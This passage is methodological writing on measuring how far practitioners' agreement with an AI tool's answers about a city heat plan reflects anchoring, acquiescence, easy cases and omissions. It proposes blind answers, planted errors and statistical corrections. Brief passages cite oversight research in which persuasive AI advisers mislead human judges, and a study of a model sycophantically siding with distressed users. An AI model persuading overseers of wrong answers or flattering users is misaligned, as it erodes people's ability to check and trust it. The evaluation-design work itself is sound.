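The most direct method is to have each evaluator answer the question, lock that answer, read the tool's answer, and then decide whether to change her own. The form keeps both versions. Suppose an evaluator is asked how much the plan does for people who live alone and chooses "about right". The tool answers "somewhat too little", because the phone calls reach only people on the register, and she changes her answer to match. The form should ask why. "I'd forgotten that people have to sign up" is a good reason and "it seems to have looked into this" is a poor one, but the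 original form would have recorded both as "agree".

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes a quiz that works this way. A team of people agrees on a guess, and a moderator records it without telling them whether it is right. The team then sees guesses from two AI teammates, with confidence scores and explanations, and can keep its own guess, adopt one of theirs or give a new one. Only the final answer earns points. Because the same people answer the same question twice, most changes between the two answers come from the AI teammates' input, though some may come from the extra time to think.

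The simplest measure of the change is the switch fraction, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) defines as the share of cases in which people changed their initial answer to match the AI's. Among cases where the evaluator and the tool disagreed at first, this share estimates *s* in the model of assent, so the city no longer has to guess it. The share of initial agreements that evaluators abandon estimates *r*. The study also measured how often people kept a correct answer when the AI's was wrong. The city could calculate this only for text questions, where it can establish the right answer.

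In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators at Duolingo, a language-learning company, labelled what short texts revealed about the speaker before seeing any model output. A senior expert, rather than the annotators, then handled revisions, auditing some labels at random and reviewing selected cases in which the annotator and the model differed. If a case was still ambiguous after the review, the annotator's label stood.

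The review was worthwhile because unaided people miss texts that deserve a label. When Duolingo compared its older, routine labels with the revised ones, the labels people had applied were nearly always right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes. But recall was often only about 0.5, meaning that people had missed about half of the texts that deserved the label. The sample was weighted towards difficult cases, which probably made recall look worse than it was.

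For the heat plan, an official in the audit office could review the mismatches in the same way. The drafter's first answer would stay on record, and she wouldn't have to decide whether the tool's criticism of her chapter was fair. But the reviewer also sees the tool's answer and may be anchored by it. A review that concentrates on mismatches will find few of the mistakes that the evaluator and the tool share.

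Answering first is slow, and evaluators who know the tool's answer is coming may put little effort into their own. Others may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just written down. If so, the switch fraction understates how far they would have followed the tool had they seen its answer first. Rosbach and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving two weeks between the pathologists' independent and AI-assisted estimates. On average, the pathologists moved about halfway to the AI's figure, whether or not this brought them closer to the truth.

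### Random assignment to blind and shown questions

Another option is to ask each evaluator each question only once. She answers a randomly chosen set of questions blind, meaning without seeing the tool's answer, and the rest after reading it. The average effect of seeing the tool's answer first is the share of non-blind answers that match the tool's, minus the share of blind answers that do. Dividing that difference by the share of blind answers that don't match gives *s*.

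With five evaluators, the city should randomise by question instead of by person. If three evaluators saw the tool's answers and two didn't, one sceptical evaluator in the smaller group could produce most of the difference between the groups. Each evaluator should answer some questions with the tool's answer and some without it, and each question should be answered both ways across the group.

The answer options have to be the same for evaluators who see the tool's answer and those who don't. Suppose the blind evaluators write a paragraph to be compared with the tool's, while the others only mark "agree" or "disagree". People often accept an answer they wouldn't have written, so the difference between the groups would include ordinary tolerance as well as anchoring. Both groups could instead use a scale from "far too little" to "too much", with only one group seeing which option the tool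 chose and why.

In one of their experiments on film trivia, Marcoccia and colleagues recorded three of the model's answers to each question in advance and showed one at random to anyone who asked for advice. This prevented failed or slow queries from affecting the results. The city should also compare how often evaluators choose "I don't know" in the two conditions, because AI advice made the trivia participants far less willing to decline a question.

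A third condition can separate the influence of the tool's conclusion from the influence of its reasons. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) describes a field experiment in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 proposed solutions to a global health problem. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw only a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a rationale.

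Random assignment adds little time per question, but it needs many ratings. If 35% of blind answers and 60% of shown answers match the tool's, estimating the difference to within ten percentage points takes about 180 ratings in each condition. The heat-plan panel can produce only 100 ratings of judgement questions in total. Those ratings aren't independent because they come from only five people, so the real uncertainty is greater than this calculation implies.

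The conditions can also affect each other. An evaluator who reads the tool's criticism of the volunteer rota in one question may repeat it in a later blind answer about staffing. Asking all the blind questions first prevents this, although evaluators will then be fresher for those questions than for the others.

### Planted errors

The city can also mix a few deliberately wrong answers in with the tool's real ones and count how often evaluators agree with the wrong ones. This measures how carefully the evaluators are checking and allows a rough correction to the agreement rate.

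Let *p* be the share of the tool's real answers that are acceptable, which is what the city wants to know. Evaluators agree with acceptable answers at a rate *t* and with wrong answers at a rate *f*. The agreement rate *A* for the real answers combines the two:

*A* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*A* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here, the planted errors provide *f*. Answers that someone has already checked and found correct provide *t*. For the heat plan's 72% agreement rate, if evaluators agree with 90% of acceptable answers:

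| Wrong answers that evaluators agree with (*f*) | Acceptable answers (*p*) |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 78% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 60% | 40% |

As *f* gets closer to *t*, small errors in either change the result more. If the two are equal, evaluators agree with right and wrong answers equally often, and their ratings contain no information about the tool.

The city should do this calculation separately for each kind of question. The evaluators agreed with 96% of the text answers. Apart from chance, *t* must be above 90% for text questions, because evaluators who agreed with only 90% of acceptable answers could not reach 96% overall. For the judgement questions, where they agreed with 60% of the answers, a *t* of 90% and an *f* of 30% give a *p* of 50%.

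Errors are harder to plant in judgements, because no passage in the plan can show that an opinion is wrong. One solution is to base the opinion on a false statement about the plan. For example, an answer could say "Night-time cover is adequate because the centres stay open until morning" when the plan closes them at 10 p.m. A careful evaluator should reject that answer even if she thinks night-time cover is adequate for some other reason. The value of *t* for judgement questions is still an assumption, because nobody can certify in advance that an opinion is acceptable.

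The closest test with experts combined planted errors with blind answers. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts scored everything blind, then saw an LLM's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the LLM's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, but discarded 8 of the 34 changes because expert opinion was unclear or nobody could verify the error from the video alone.

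The experts noticed the remaining 26 errors only some of the time. Their agreement ratings would rank a randomly chosen altered score below a randomly chosen accurate one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the LLM's unaltered scores also seemed to help, as the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the researcher who set the reference scores had read the LLM's comments. If those comments influenced the reference scores, experts who moved towards the LLM's scores could appear more accurate than they were.

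Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. People can plant only the mistakes they think of, and a screening step like Dong and colleagues' removes those that are hardest to verify. Inserting an error can also disturb the text around it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers in which an LLM had inserted contradictions. Human raters examined 50 of these and found that 34% didn't flow from the neighbouring sentences and 8% were obviously written by AI. All the AI reviewers did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted ones.

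If practitioners also do worse on real mistakes, the planted errors will give too low a value for *f*, and the formula will overstate the share of acceptable answers. A city that measured *f* as 30% when it was really 50% would report that 70% of the answers were acceptable instead of 55%.

At least one planted error should be an omission. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Practitioners also tend to judge what is in front of them, so they may miss omissions too. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence would have scored 100. The heat-plan test guards against this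 by measuring *t* as well as *f*.

Organisers must tell evaluators about the planted errors afterwards, because evaluators use the plan at work. A manager who leaves the session believing that cooling centres open at 30°C instead of 32°C may pass that on to volunteers. Evaluators may also resent the deception if they learn about it from someone else. Before they leave, the organisers should show them each planted error beside the correct passage and let them withdraw their ratings. The organisers should also make sure that managers don't learn how many errors each person caught.

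It is harder to decide how much to tell evaluators beforehand. If they know that some answers are deliberately wrong, they will probably check more carefully than usual, and *f* will be too low. Dong and colleagues told their experts that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but didn't mention any alterations. That seems a reasonable compromise for a panel of colleagues. Even so, an evaluator who catches one absurd answer may distrust the answers she rates afterwards, which would lower *t* for them.

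### Showing half the evaluators the opposite answer

For a judgement question, the city can give half the evaluators the tool's real answer and the other half an equally well-argued case for the opposite. For example, the first group reads that the plan does too little for people who live alone, while the second reads that it does enough, citing its phone calls and home visits. Suppose 60% of the first group and 65% of the second agree with the answer they read. These figures add to 125%, so, leaving aside sampling error, at least 25% of evaluators would have agreed with whichever answer they saw.

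The reversed statements that measure acquiescence change only the wording. In this design, each version comes with its own argument, so the 25% also includes people who would find a good argument for either side persuasive. The two answers must be mutually exclusive, because someone who thinks the plan does barely enough could sincerely accept mild versions of both.

Researchers have used a similar method, called consultancy, to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. An adviser argues for one answer to a question and is right only half the time, so a judge who always defers will also be right only half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people and models judged such arguments. In one, judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. A high agreement rate may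 therefore reflect a tool's skill at arguing as much as the quality of its conclusions.

Recchia and colleagues' own experiment suggests a variation. They gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers, chosen so that a version of GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it. This had no overall advantage, but it made people more accurate when the model was wrong. Heat-plan evaluators who saw arguments for both sides would have to choose between them instead of accepting the only one offered.

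The main drawback of opposite answers is that half the ratings are of conclusions that weren't the tool's own, so they can't count towards its agreement rate. Writing the opposites is difficult, because a weak argument for "enough" would make the panel look more independent than it is. The tool can draft them, which at least keeps the style the same. The method adds nothing for text questions, since the opposite of a correct answer is just a planted error. Evaluators need the same explanation afterwards, or some will remember the tool's assessment of a plan as positive when it was negative.

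### Mixing in human-written answers

A 72% agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same evaluators would agree with a competent colleague. If answers written by an official outside the panel received 75%, the tool would be close to human standard, and most of the disagreement would reflect differences of opinion. If the official's answers received 95%, the tool would be doing badly. Anchoring and acquiescence affect both sets of ratings, so they distort the comparison less than either percentage alone. Evaluators shouldn't know who wrote each answer.

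In Safaei and Longo's experiment with briefing notes, only one of the two panels of retired officials knew about the software, so the experiment could also test whether knowing affected the scores. Both panels used a rubric and judged the notes as a senior decision-maker, such as a deputy minister, would. If the informed panel had scored the same notes lower, that would suggest prejudice against software, although two small panels can also differ because of who is on them.

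The judges in Safaei and Longo's study concluded that the software could not write useful briefings alone, but that its drafts might supplement analysts' work. The software was GPT-2, a very early language model, so this finding is only of historical interest.

*Man vs. Machine* (Keenan, Koo and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that separated the effect of the text from that of the label. The researchers sent 366 readers in 11 countries blog posts about food policy research, some written by people and others by ChatGPT. They told some readers that people had written their post and others that AI had, regardless of the true author, which they revealed after the survey. Readers rated the AI posts lower than the human ones when they believed people had written them, but not when they believed AI had. Concealing the author therefore doesn't simply remove a bias against AI, and ratings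 of unlabelled answers may not predict how practitioners will respond to a tool they know is AI.

The most relevant comparison to the heat-plan test is *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (Ke, Zhou and Zhao, 2025). Ke, Zhou and Zhao selected ten papers from a Chinese journal on social security, on subjects such as pensions, care for older people and insurance for delivery riders. They removed each paper's policy recommendations and had GPT-4o and a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, write new ones from the remaining text. For each paper, three experts ranked the original recommendations and the two AI-written sets, which were shown in random order, without being told who wrote them. DeepSeek-R1 came first for nine papers and second for the other. GPT-4o came last for nine, and the human researchers usually came second.

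This result is weaker evidence for DeepSeek-R1 than it seems. The human recommendations were in paragraphs and the models' were in bullet points, which would have revealed who wrote them, so Ke and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 condense the human text into bullet points. Other experts checked that the meaning had survived, but condensing an argument removes much of its detail, and the study praised DeepSeek-R1 partly for its detail. For the delivery riders, DeepSeek-R1 gave specific contribution rates, fines and a German precedent, while the condensed human version was a list of general measures. It would have been fairer to have a model outside the competition edit all three texts in the same way. The ranking also shows only which set the experts preferred, not whether they would have accepted any of them.

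Reviewers may still guess who wrote a text after the name is removed. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues gave reviewers 32 one-page research proposals, some written by AI and some by people. All used the same template and formatting, and ChatGPT had corrected the spelling and grammar of the human ones. The four human reviewers still recognised 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones. They suspected AI when a proposal looked too clean, lacked citations or had a timetable in round numbers, and suspected a person when it used insiders' jargon or "we". But they gave the two groups almost identical average scores, about 3.5 out of 5.

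In the heat-plan test, a reference to "the July business with the county" would reveal a human author immediately. After evaluators rate each answer, the form can ask them to guess whether a person or the AI wrote it. If they guess right far more often than chance, the city should treat the ratings as only partly blind. Writing the human answers also takes time. An official who spends 15 minutes on each answer would need five hours to write 20, and the result would then depend on how good that official is.

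### Requiring a supporting passage

A test can also require evaluators to cite the passage that supports each "agree" or "disagree", which makes it harder to agree without checking. The form should hide the tool's own quotation until the evaluator has chosen a passage, because otherwise she could copy it.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how different kinds of supporting information affect people's ability to judge AI answers. They gave 162 members of the public 15 answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers made these by asking the same model for plausible but incorrect answers and editing them to match the real ones in format and detail. This would also be a good way to write planted errors for the heat plan.

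One group could consult the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. A third saw an explanation from an LLM that the researchers had instructed to justify the answer. The last two rows of the table are approximate values derived from the study's acceptance and accuracy figures and do not appear in the study itself.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
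| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct decisions | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per answer | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Correct answers accepted (*t*) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (*f*) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The tool was right 70% of the time for everyone. People who saw an AI explanation accepted 86.5% of its answers, including more than half of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy wasn't significantly lower, because they also accepted nearly all the correct answers. They were the fastest and trusted the tool most. A city that looked only at the agreement rate would have preferred this format, even though it was the one in which people checked least.

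For answers that were lists or summaries, people with the full article were also significantly more accurate than those with the AI's explanation. People given three paragraphs of the article tended to reject too many answers, perhaps because the evidence they needed was elsewhere in it. Many of the answers about the heat plan draw on several chapters, so evaluators should have the whole document open.

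The experiment didn't require anyone to cite a passage, and practitioners may be more careful than its participants, who were members of the public reading about grouse. The group given the full article came closest to citing passages, since its members had to find the evidence themselves. They took almost twice as long as the group given AI explanations, and finding evidence in a heat plan would probably take longer still, because a heat plan is much longer than a news article.

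Citations are most useful for questions about the text. A page number is often enough and takes less time than copying out a sentence. For judgement questions, an evaluator may correctly reject an answer because of an event the plan doesn't mention, so the form should accept "from experience" as a source. An evaluator also can't cite a passage to show that the plan omits something.

### A two-hour plan for the heat-plan panel

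The following plan is invented, like the rest of the example. It combines blind answers to some of the judgement questions with four planted errors, and takes each of the five evaluators two hours.

| Step | Minutes | What the evaluator does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction | 10 | Reads the instructions, including a warning that the tool can be wrong, and tries a practice question |
| Reading | 15 | Rereads the plan |
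| Blind questions | 32 | Answers eight judgement questions on a scale, with a sentence of explanation for each |
| Comparison | 12 | Sees the tool's answers to those eight, keeps or changes her own, and says why |
| Shown questions | 42 | Judges 26 answers: ten to text questions, twelve to judgement questions and four planted errors |
| Debriefing | 9 | Learns which answers were planted and sees the correct passages |

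The times are based on four minutes for each blind question and about 97 seconds for each of the 26 answers, the latter being the lawyers' average pace in the PASTA study. The panel's time comes to ten hours, compared with about four for the original form at the same pace, without rereading the plan.

Before the session, the organiser randomly divides the twenty judgement questions into five groups of four, A to E. The first evaluator answers groups A and B blind, the second B and C, the third C and D, the fourth D and E, and the fifth E and A. Two people therefore answer each question blind and the other three see the tool's answer first, which gives 40 blind answers and 60 made after seeing the tool's. Someone outside the panel places the tool's answers on the same scale in advance, so that a match is defined the same way in both conditions.

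The planted errors are in answers to four extra questions, so all 30 of the tool's real answers stay in the test. One answer counts libraries as cooling centres although they don't meet the plan's definition. Another says that every district will have a centre but leaves out "subject to funding". A third lists the groups at risk but omits one that the plan includes. The last is the opinion about night-time cover, which relies on the wrong closing time. For the text questions, evaluators give a page number with each mark.

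Suppose that evaluators choose the tool's option in 14 of the 40 answers they give blind (35%) and in 36 of the 60 they give after seeing the tool's answer (60%). This implies that 38% of the answers that would otherwise have differed from the tool's switched to match it. The difference of 25 percentage points has a margin of error of about 19 points, or more once the analyst allows for the answers coming from only five people. The city could reasonably conclude that seeing the tool's answer first increased agreement, but not by how much.

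Suppose also that evaluators accept the planted errors in 6 of 20 ratings (30%). With a *t* of 90%, the formula suggests that half of the tool's judgement answers are acceptable. But 6 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 54%, which would put the acceptable share anywhere from 62% down to 17%. Four planted errors can show whether the panel was checking at all, but they are too few to support a precise correction.

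With so few people, the comparison step may be the most informative. Evaluators differed from the tool in 26 of their 40 blind answers. Suppose they then adopt its answer in ten of those cases. If their explanations mention a forgotten passage or a fact in eight of the ten, the tool was mostly helping them remember the plan. If they do so in only one, the city should give more weight to the 35% agreement before evaluators saw the tool's answers than to the 60% afterward.

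The plan leaves out opposite answers and human-written ones because each would split the 100 ratings of judgement questions into still smaller groups. If the city has only one hour per evaluator, it should drop the planted errors before the blind questions. Blind questions require no deception, and their results don't depend on how well someone has imitated the tool's mistakes.

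## What an agreement rate shows and what it leaves out

Many organisations will use the original form instead of a two-hour session, and will report a single agreement rate, like the 72% for the heat plan. That figure counts "unsure" as not agreeing, and other questions or other practitioners would have produced a different one.

### How uncertain the 72% is

The usual 95% confidence interval for a percentage is:

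*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If evaluators agree with the tool in 72% of 150 ratings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 79%. The formula assumes that the ratings are independent, as if 150 strangers had each rated a different answer. But if the tool misreads the volunteer rota, several evaluators will probably reject the same answer, and their ratings will partly repeat the same information.

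Statisticians call this clustering. They measure it with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two ratings of the same answer are no more alike than ratings of different answers, and 1 if ratings of the same answer are always identical. With *m* ratings per answer, the variance of the agreement rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 150 ratings then carry about as much information as 68 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 61% and 83%. The 0.3 is an assumption, but the city could estimate ρ from the ratings.

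Ratings also cluster by evaluator, because a lenient evaluator is probably lenient about all 30 answers. Each rating shares its answer with four other ratings and its evaluator with 29, so even a weak correlation of 0.05 within evaluators raises the design effect to 1 + 4 × 0.3 + 29 × 0.05 = 3.65.

| Assumption | Effective number of ratings | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ratings are independent | 150 | 65–79% |
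| Ratings of the same answer correlate at 0.3 | 68 | 61–83% |
| Ratings by the same evaluator also correlate at 0.05 | 41 | 58–86% |

Adding more questions would help only to a limited extent. Even if the same five people rated thousands of answers, their differences in leniency would leave a margin of error of about nine points either way, and that estimate is probably too small because it is based on so few people.

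Ratings of the same answer are correlated partly because text questions are easier than judgement questions, which is a reason to calculate a separate interval for each kind. For the judgement questions, where 60 of 100 ratings were "agree", a correlation of 0.3 within answers gives an interval from 46% to 74%. For the text questions, the usual formula gives an impossible upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, runs from 87% to 99% before adjusting for correlation within answers.

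If the city only wants to know what these five people think of these 30 answers, it doesn't need an interval, because it asked all five about every answer and the 72% is exact. An interval is useful for generalising, for example to other questions about the plan or to the other seven people who know it from work. It can't support generalising to other documents, because the city tested only one plan, and how much the rate varies between documents can't be estimated from one.

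*DOCKET* can estimate that variation because its public comments cover 558 proposed US regulations. The researchers calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling whole rules, with all the comments on each, and recalculating the agreement rate each time. The 75% agreement rate among human commenters has an interval from 69% to 81%. A city that wanted a rate for heat plans in general would need to test the tool on several plans and resample them in the same way.

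None of these intervals accounts for bias. In the earlier example, evaluators would have agreed with the tool only 55% of the time if they had not seen its answers, and all three intervals in the table exclude that true figure. Collecting more ratings with the same form would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

### Correcting for chance

The formula for Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance, is:

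κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matches, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if the two had each kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random.

An endorsement design can't provide a kappa between the evaluators and the AI, because the AI has no independent labels to compare with the evaluators' marks. If an analyst entered "agree" for the AI on every answer, the observed match would be 72%, and the expected match would also be 72% because every AI label is "agree". Kappa would therefore be 0, even if the agreement rate were 20% or 99%.

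The city can calculate kappa between pairs of evaluators to measure how consistently they react to the tool's answers. It can also have evaluators answer the same questions without seeing the tool's answers and then compare the two sets, as Choi and colleagues did with their policy experts.

Kappa between evaluators can be low even when the tool is good. Suppose two evaluators rate 100 answers. Both accept 90 of them, and each rejects five that the other accepts. They match on 90% of the answers, but because each accepts 95%, the match rate expected by chance is slightly higher, at 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

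Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two options, its chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answers the two evaluators accept. Here π is 0.95, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.89.

| Both accept | Both reject | Only one accepts | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
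| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The negative kappa in the first row reflects the fact that the two evaluators never rejected the same answer. The counts would look much the same if both had accepted everything out of habit and occasionally ticked the wrong box. In the second row, they agree that five answers are bad, which is good evidence that they can recognise a bad answer. Kappa rises by almost half a point between these rows, while AC1 hardly changes. Researchers often treat the negative kappa as a flaw in the statistic and report AC1 instead, which makes sense if the question is how often two evaluators give the same mark. Publishing the counts also lets readers see whether the evaluators rejected any of the same answers.

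The same thing happened in a real evaluation of AI answers. Shortly before Iceland's referendum on resuming European Union membership talks, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a service that answers questions about the EU. Five students with a background in European affairs judged 449 answers on seven yes/no criteria. Of these answers, 82 had at least two raters, enough for a rough measure of consistency. The kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

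| Criterion | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free of hallucinations | 73.5% | −0.21 | 0.66 |
| Factually accurate | 75.6% | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Cites relevant sources | 75.6% | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Publishable with minor edits | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Einarsson and colleagues attribute the negative value to reviewers judging nearly all answers free of hallucinations (invented content), and they rely on AC1. But the published figures also imply that two reviewers almost never found a hallucination in the same answer. The reviewers may have had different ideas of what counts as one, or each may have caught errors the other missed. An AC1 of 0.66 doesn't show which explanation is right, so someone would have to check the answers.

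The choice of statistic also affects which criterion looks more reliable. Reviewers gave matching marks equally often on accuracy and on the relevance of sources, but kappa is higher for relevance and AC1 is higher for accuracy. Evaluators who report only one of these statistics should at least state how often reviewers gave each mark.

Agreement between evaluators also affects the uncertainty of the 72%. With only two possible marks, Fleiss' kappa nearly equals the correlation ρ in the design effect. If the heat-plan evaluators nearly always mark an answer the same way, the city can be more confident in the verdict on that answer, but it has fewer independent pieces of evidence about the tool as a whole.

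### Easy cases

*Evaluating generative artificial intelligence’s limitations in health policy identification and interpretation*, by Wilson, Weets and colleagues, shows how much easy cases can raise an agreement rate. The team's project catalogues health laws around the world. They asked Perplexity Pro, an AI search tool, whether each country had a law requiring routine childhood vaccination and whether its government could require vaccination in an emergency. They compared the replies with their own researchers' earlier findings.

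The tool and the researchers matched on 78% of 388 answers. In 157 of the matches, both had found no relevant law. Without those cases, agreement was 63% (146 of 231). A tool that said "no" for every country would have matched the researchers on at least 157 answers, or 40% of the total.

Agreement also differed more between regions when the easy cases were left out. It fell from 87% to 75% in the Western Pacific and from 76% to 45% in Africa. The tool dates from 2024, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the same calculation applies to newer tools.

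Removing the shared "no" answers while keeping every mismatch can only lower the agreement rate, but the lower figure isn't automatically better. A correct "no" is useful to someone who needs to know whether a country requires vaccination, so it makes sense to publish both figures.

In the heat-plan test, a question such as "Does the plan mention cooling centres?" is obviously easy. Some answers to judgement questions look like analysis but are also easy to produce. "The plan would benefit from clearer targets and more secure funding" is true of almost any plan, so an evaluator could sincerely agree with it even if the tool had never received the document.

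The models in *DOCKET* tended to write in this general way. They commented on 78–99% of a proposal's provisions, while people commented on 46%. About 60% of GPT-5-mini's points were procedural, compared with 16% of people's, and fewer than 1% drew on experience, compared with 6%. About 86% of its points were requests to modify the rule and only 5% opposed it, compared with 30% of people's points. Evaluators would probably accept many mild procedural suggestions without necessarily learning much from them.

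The city could measure this by having the same model answer the judgement questions without the plan and mixing those answers with the real ones. If evaluators agreed with 50% of the answers written without the plan, the tool's 60% would be much less impressive. As with planted errors, the city would have to explain this to the evaluators afterwards.

### How often people agree with each other

When evaluators disagree, no answer can match all of them. If they would split three to two on a yes/no question, even the best answer matches only 60% of them. The limit is less strict when evaluators are asked whether they agree with an answer, because people sometimes accept an answer they wouldn't have given. Still, the 60% agreement on judgement questions about the heat plan could be close to the best possible result or far below it, depending on how much the evaluators' opinions differ.

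Researchers often compare human–AI agreement with agreement between people. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for an LLM that judges whether chatbots' replies break rules against behaviour such as flattering users. The LLM and two people separately labelled each of 90 replies. The LLM agreed with a person 86.7% of the time (a kappa of 0.71), almost as often as two people agreed with each other (88.9%, a kappa of 0.76).

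In a second set of 180 replies, 20 for each of nine rules, the results were less even. On flattery, the LLM agreed with people 70% of the time, while people agreed with each other 90% of the time. On speech designed to sound artificially human, the rates were 82.5% and 75%. These figures are imprecise because each comparison between people rests on 20 replies. But they show how an overall rate near the human level can hide a subject on which the AI does much worse. The heat-plan tool could likewise do as well as a colleague on staffing and badly on medical risk.

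Comparisons with a majority need more care. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked 288 people which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. GPT-5-mini chose the same argument as the majority 72% of the time, while two people chose the same one 56% of the time. Because the second figure measures agreement between individuals rather than with the majority, the gap doesn't show that the model understood people better than they understood each other.

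But a majority is easier to match than an individual, because individual quirks cancel out. Suppose that in every pair of arguments, 67% of people prefer the more popular one. Two people would then agree about 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²), as in the study. A model that sides with the majority 72% of the time would agree with a randomly chosen person only about 57% of the time (0.72 × 0.67 + 0.28 × 0.33). Under this simple assumption, the model agrees with a typical person about as often as another person would, and its apparent 16-point advantage nearly disappears.

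For a fairer comparison, Bamberger and colleagues also left out one person at a time and compared how well that person and the model agreed with everyone else. The model matched or did better than the omitted person 84% of the time, but the study covered only one topic. If the city compared the tool with a majority verdict from its five evaluators, it would also need to leave out one evaluator at a time.

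The original heat-plan form can't provide a human baseline for the 72%, because it measures how often two evaluators react to the tool's answer in the same way, not how often they would have given the same answer themselves. The two-hour plan can provide a baseline for judgement questions, because two people answer each of the twenty questions blind. In that example, the tool matched 35% of the blind answers. If the two people matched each other on 8 of the 20 questions (40%), the tool would agree with an evaluator nearly as often as a colleague does. If they matched on 16 (80%), the tool would be doing badly. With only 20 pairs, though, a result of 40% is compatible with true agreement from about 20% to 60%.

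Evaluators can also agree because they all lack the same knowledge. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who described distressing situations. Sometimes the model sided with the writer's account of events, such as who was to blame. Lay raters, by majority vote, detected only 60% of the cases that both clinically trained raters had identified. The model sided with writers more when told to act as a friend than when acting as a therapist, but lay raters found the two versions similarly helpful.

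A panel of heat-plan evaluators who all manage buildings might likewise approve wrong advice about which medicines make people vulnerable to heat.

### What the tool never said

Evaluators can't disagree with something that isn't in the answer, so even a 95% agreement rate can conceal serious gaps.

In a second part of their study, Wilson and colleagues could count omissions because their researchers had their own answers. They asked the tool for details of laws on quarantine and isolation, such as how governments enforce them. Of the tool's 1,552 answers, 1,040 (67%) matched the researchers' answers. The other 512 differed for three reasons.

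| Reason for the mismatch | Answers | Share of mismatches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool missed information that the researchers had found | 337 | 66% |
| The tool gave wrong information | 138 | 27% |
| The tool found information that the researchers had missed | 37 | 7% |

Omissions were more than twice as common as errors. If the researchers had instead read the tool's answers and marked whether they agreed, rejecting only the 138 wrong ones, the agreement rate for the same output would have been 91%. Experts would notice some of the omissions, especially where the tool found no law at all, so 91% is an upper limit. But the example gives an idea of how much the study design could change the result.

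A developer can also raise the agreement rate by having the tool answer fewer questions. Suppose the ten most disputed judgement answers about the heat plan received only 20 of their 50 possible "agree" marks. Without those answers, the overall rate would rise from 72% to 88% (88 of 100), even though the tool would no longer address the hardest questions.

Declined answers cause a similar problem. The Icelandic service could answer from an archive of expert articles written between 2011 and 2013 or from a web search. When the archive didn't cover a question, the model usually reported this instead of answering. As a result, reviewers judged the question answered in only 48.5% of evaluations of archive answers, compared with 91.5% for web answers.

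Which system looks better depends on whether those unanswered questions count. Across all evaluations, reviewers considered 67% of the web answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 52% of the archive answers. Among answers that addressed the question, the archive did better, at 87% to the web's 72%. This second comparison isn't quite fair either, because the archive may have answered easier questions. Einarsson and colleagues argue that admitting a gap is close to what a public service should do, even though their scoring counted it as a failure.

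The heat-plan form has no good place for a reply like "The plan doesn't contain enough information to judge this". An evaluator might agree because the reply is honest, or disagree because a person could have worked out more from the annexes. The city should count these replies separately and report how many there were.

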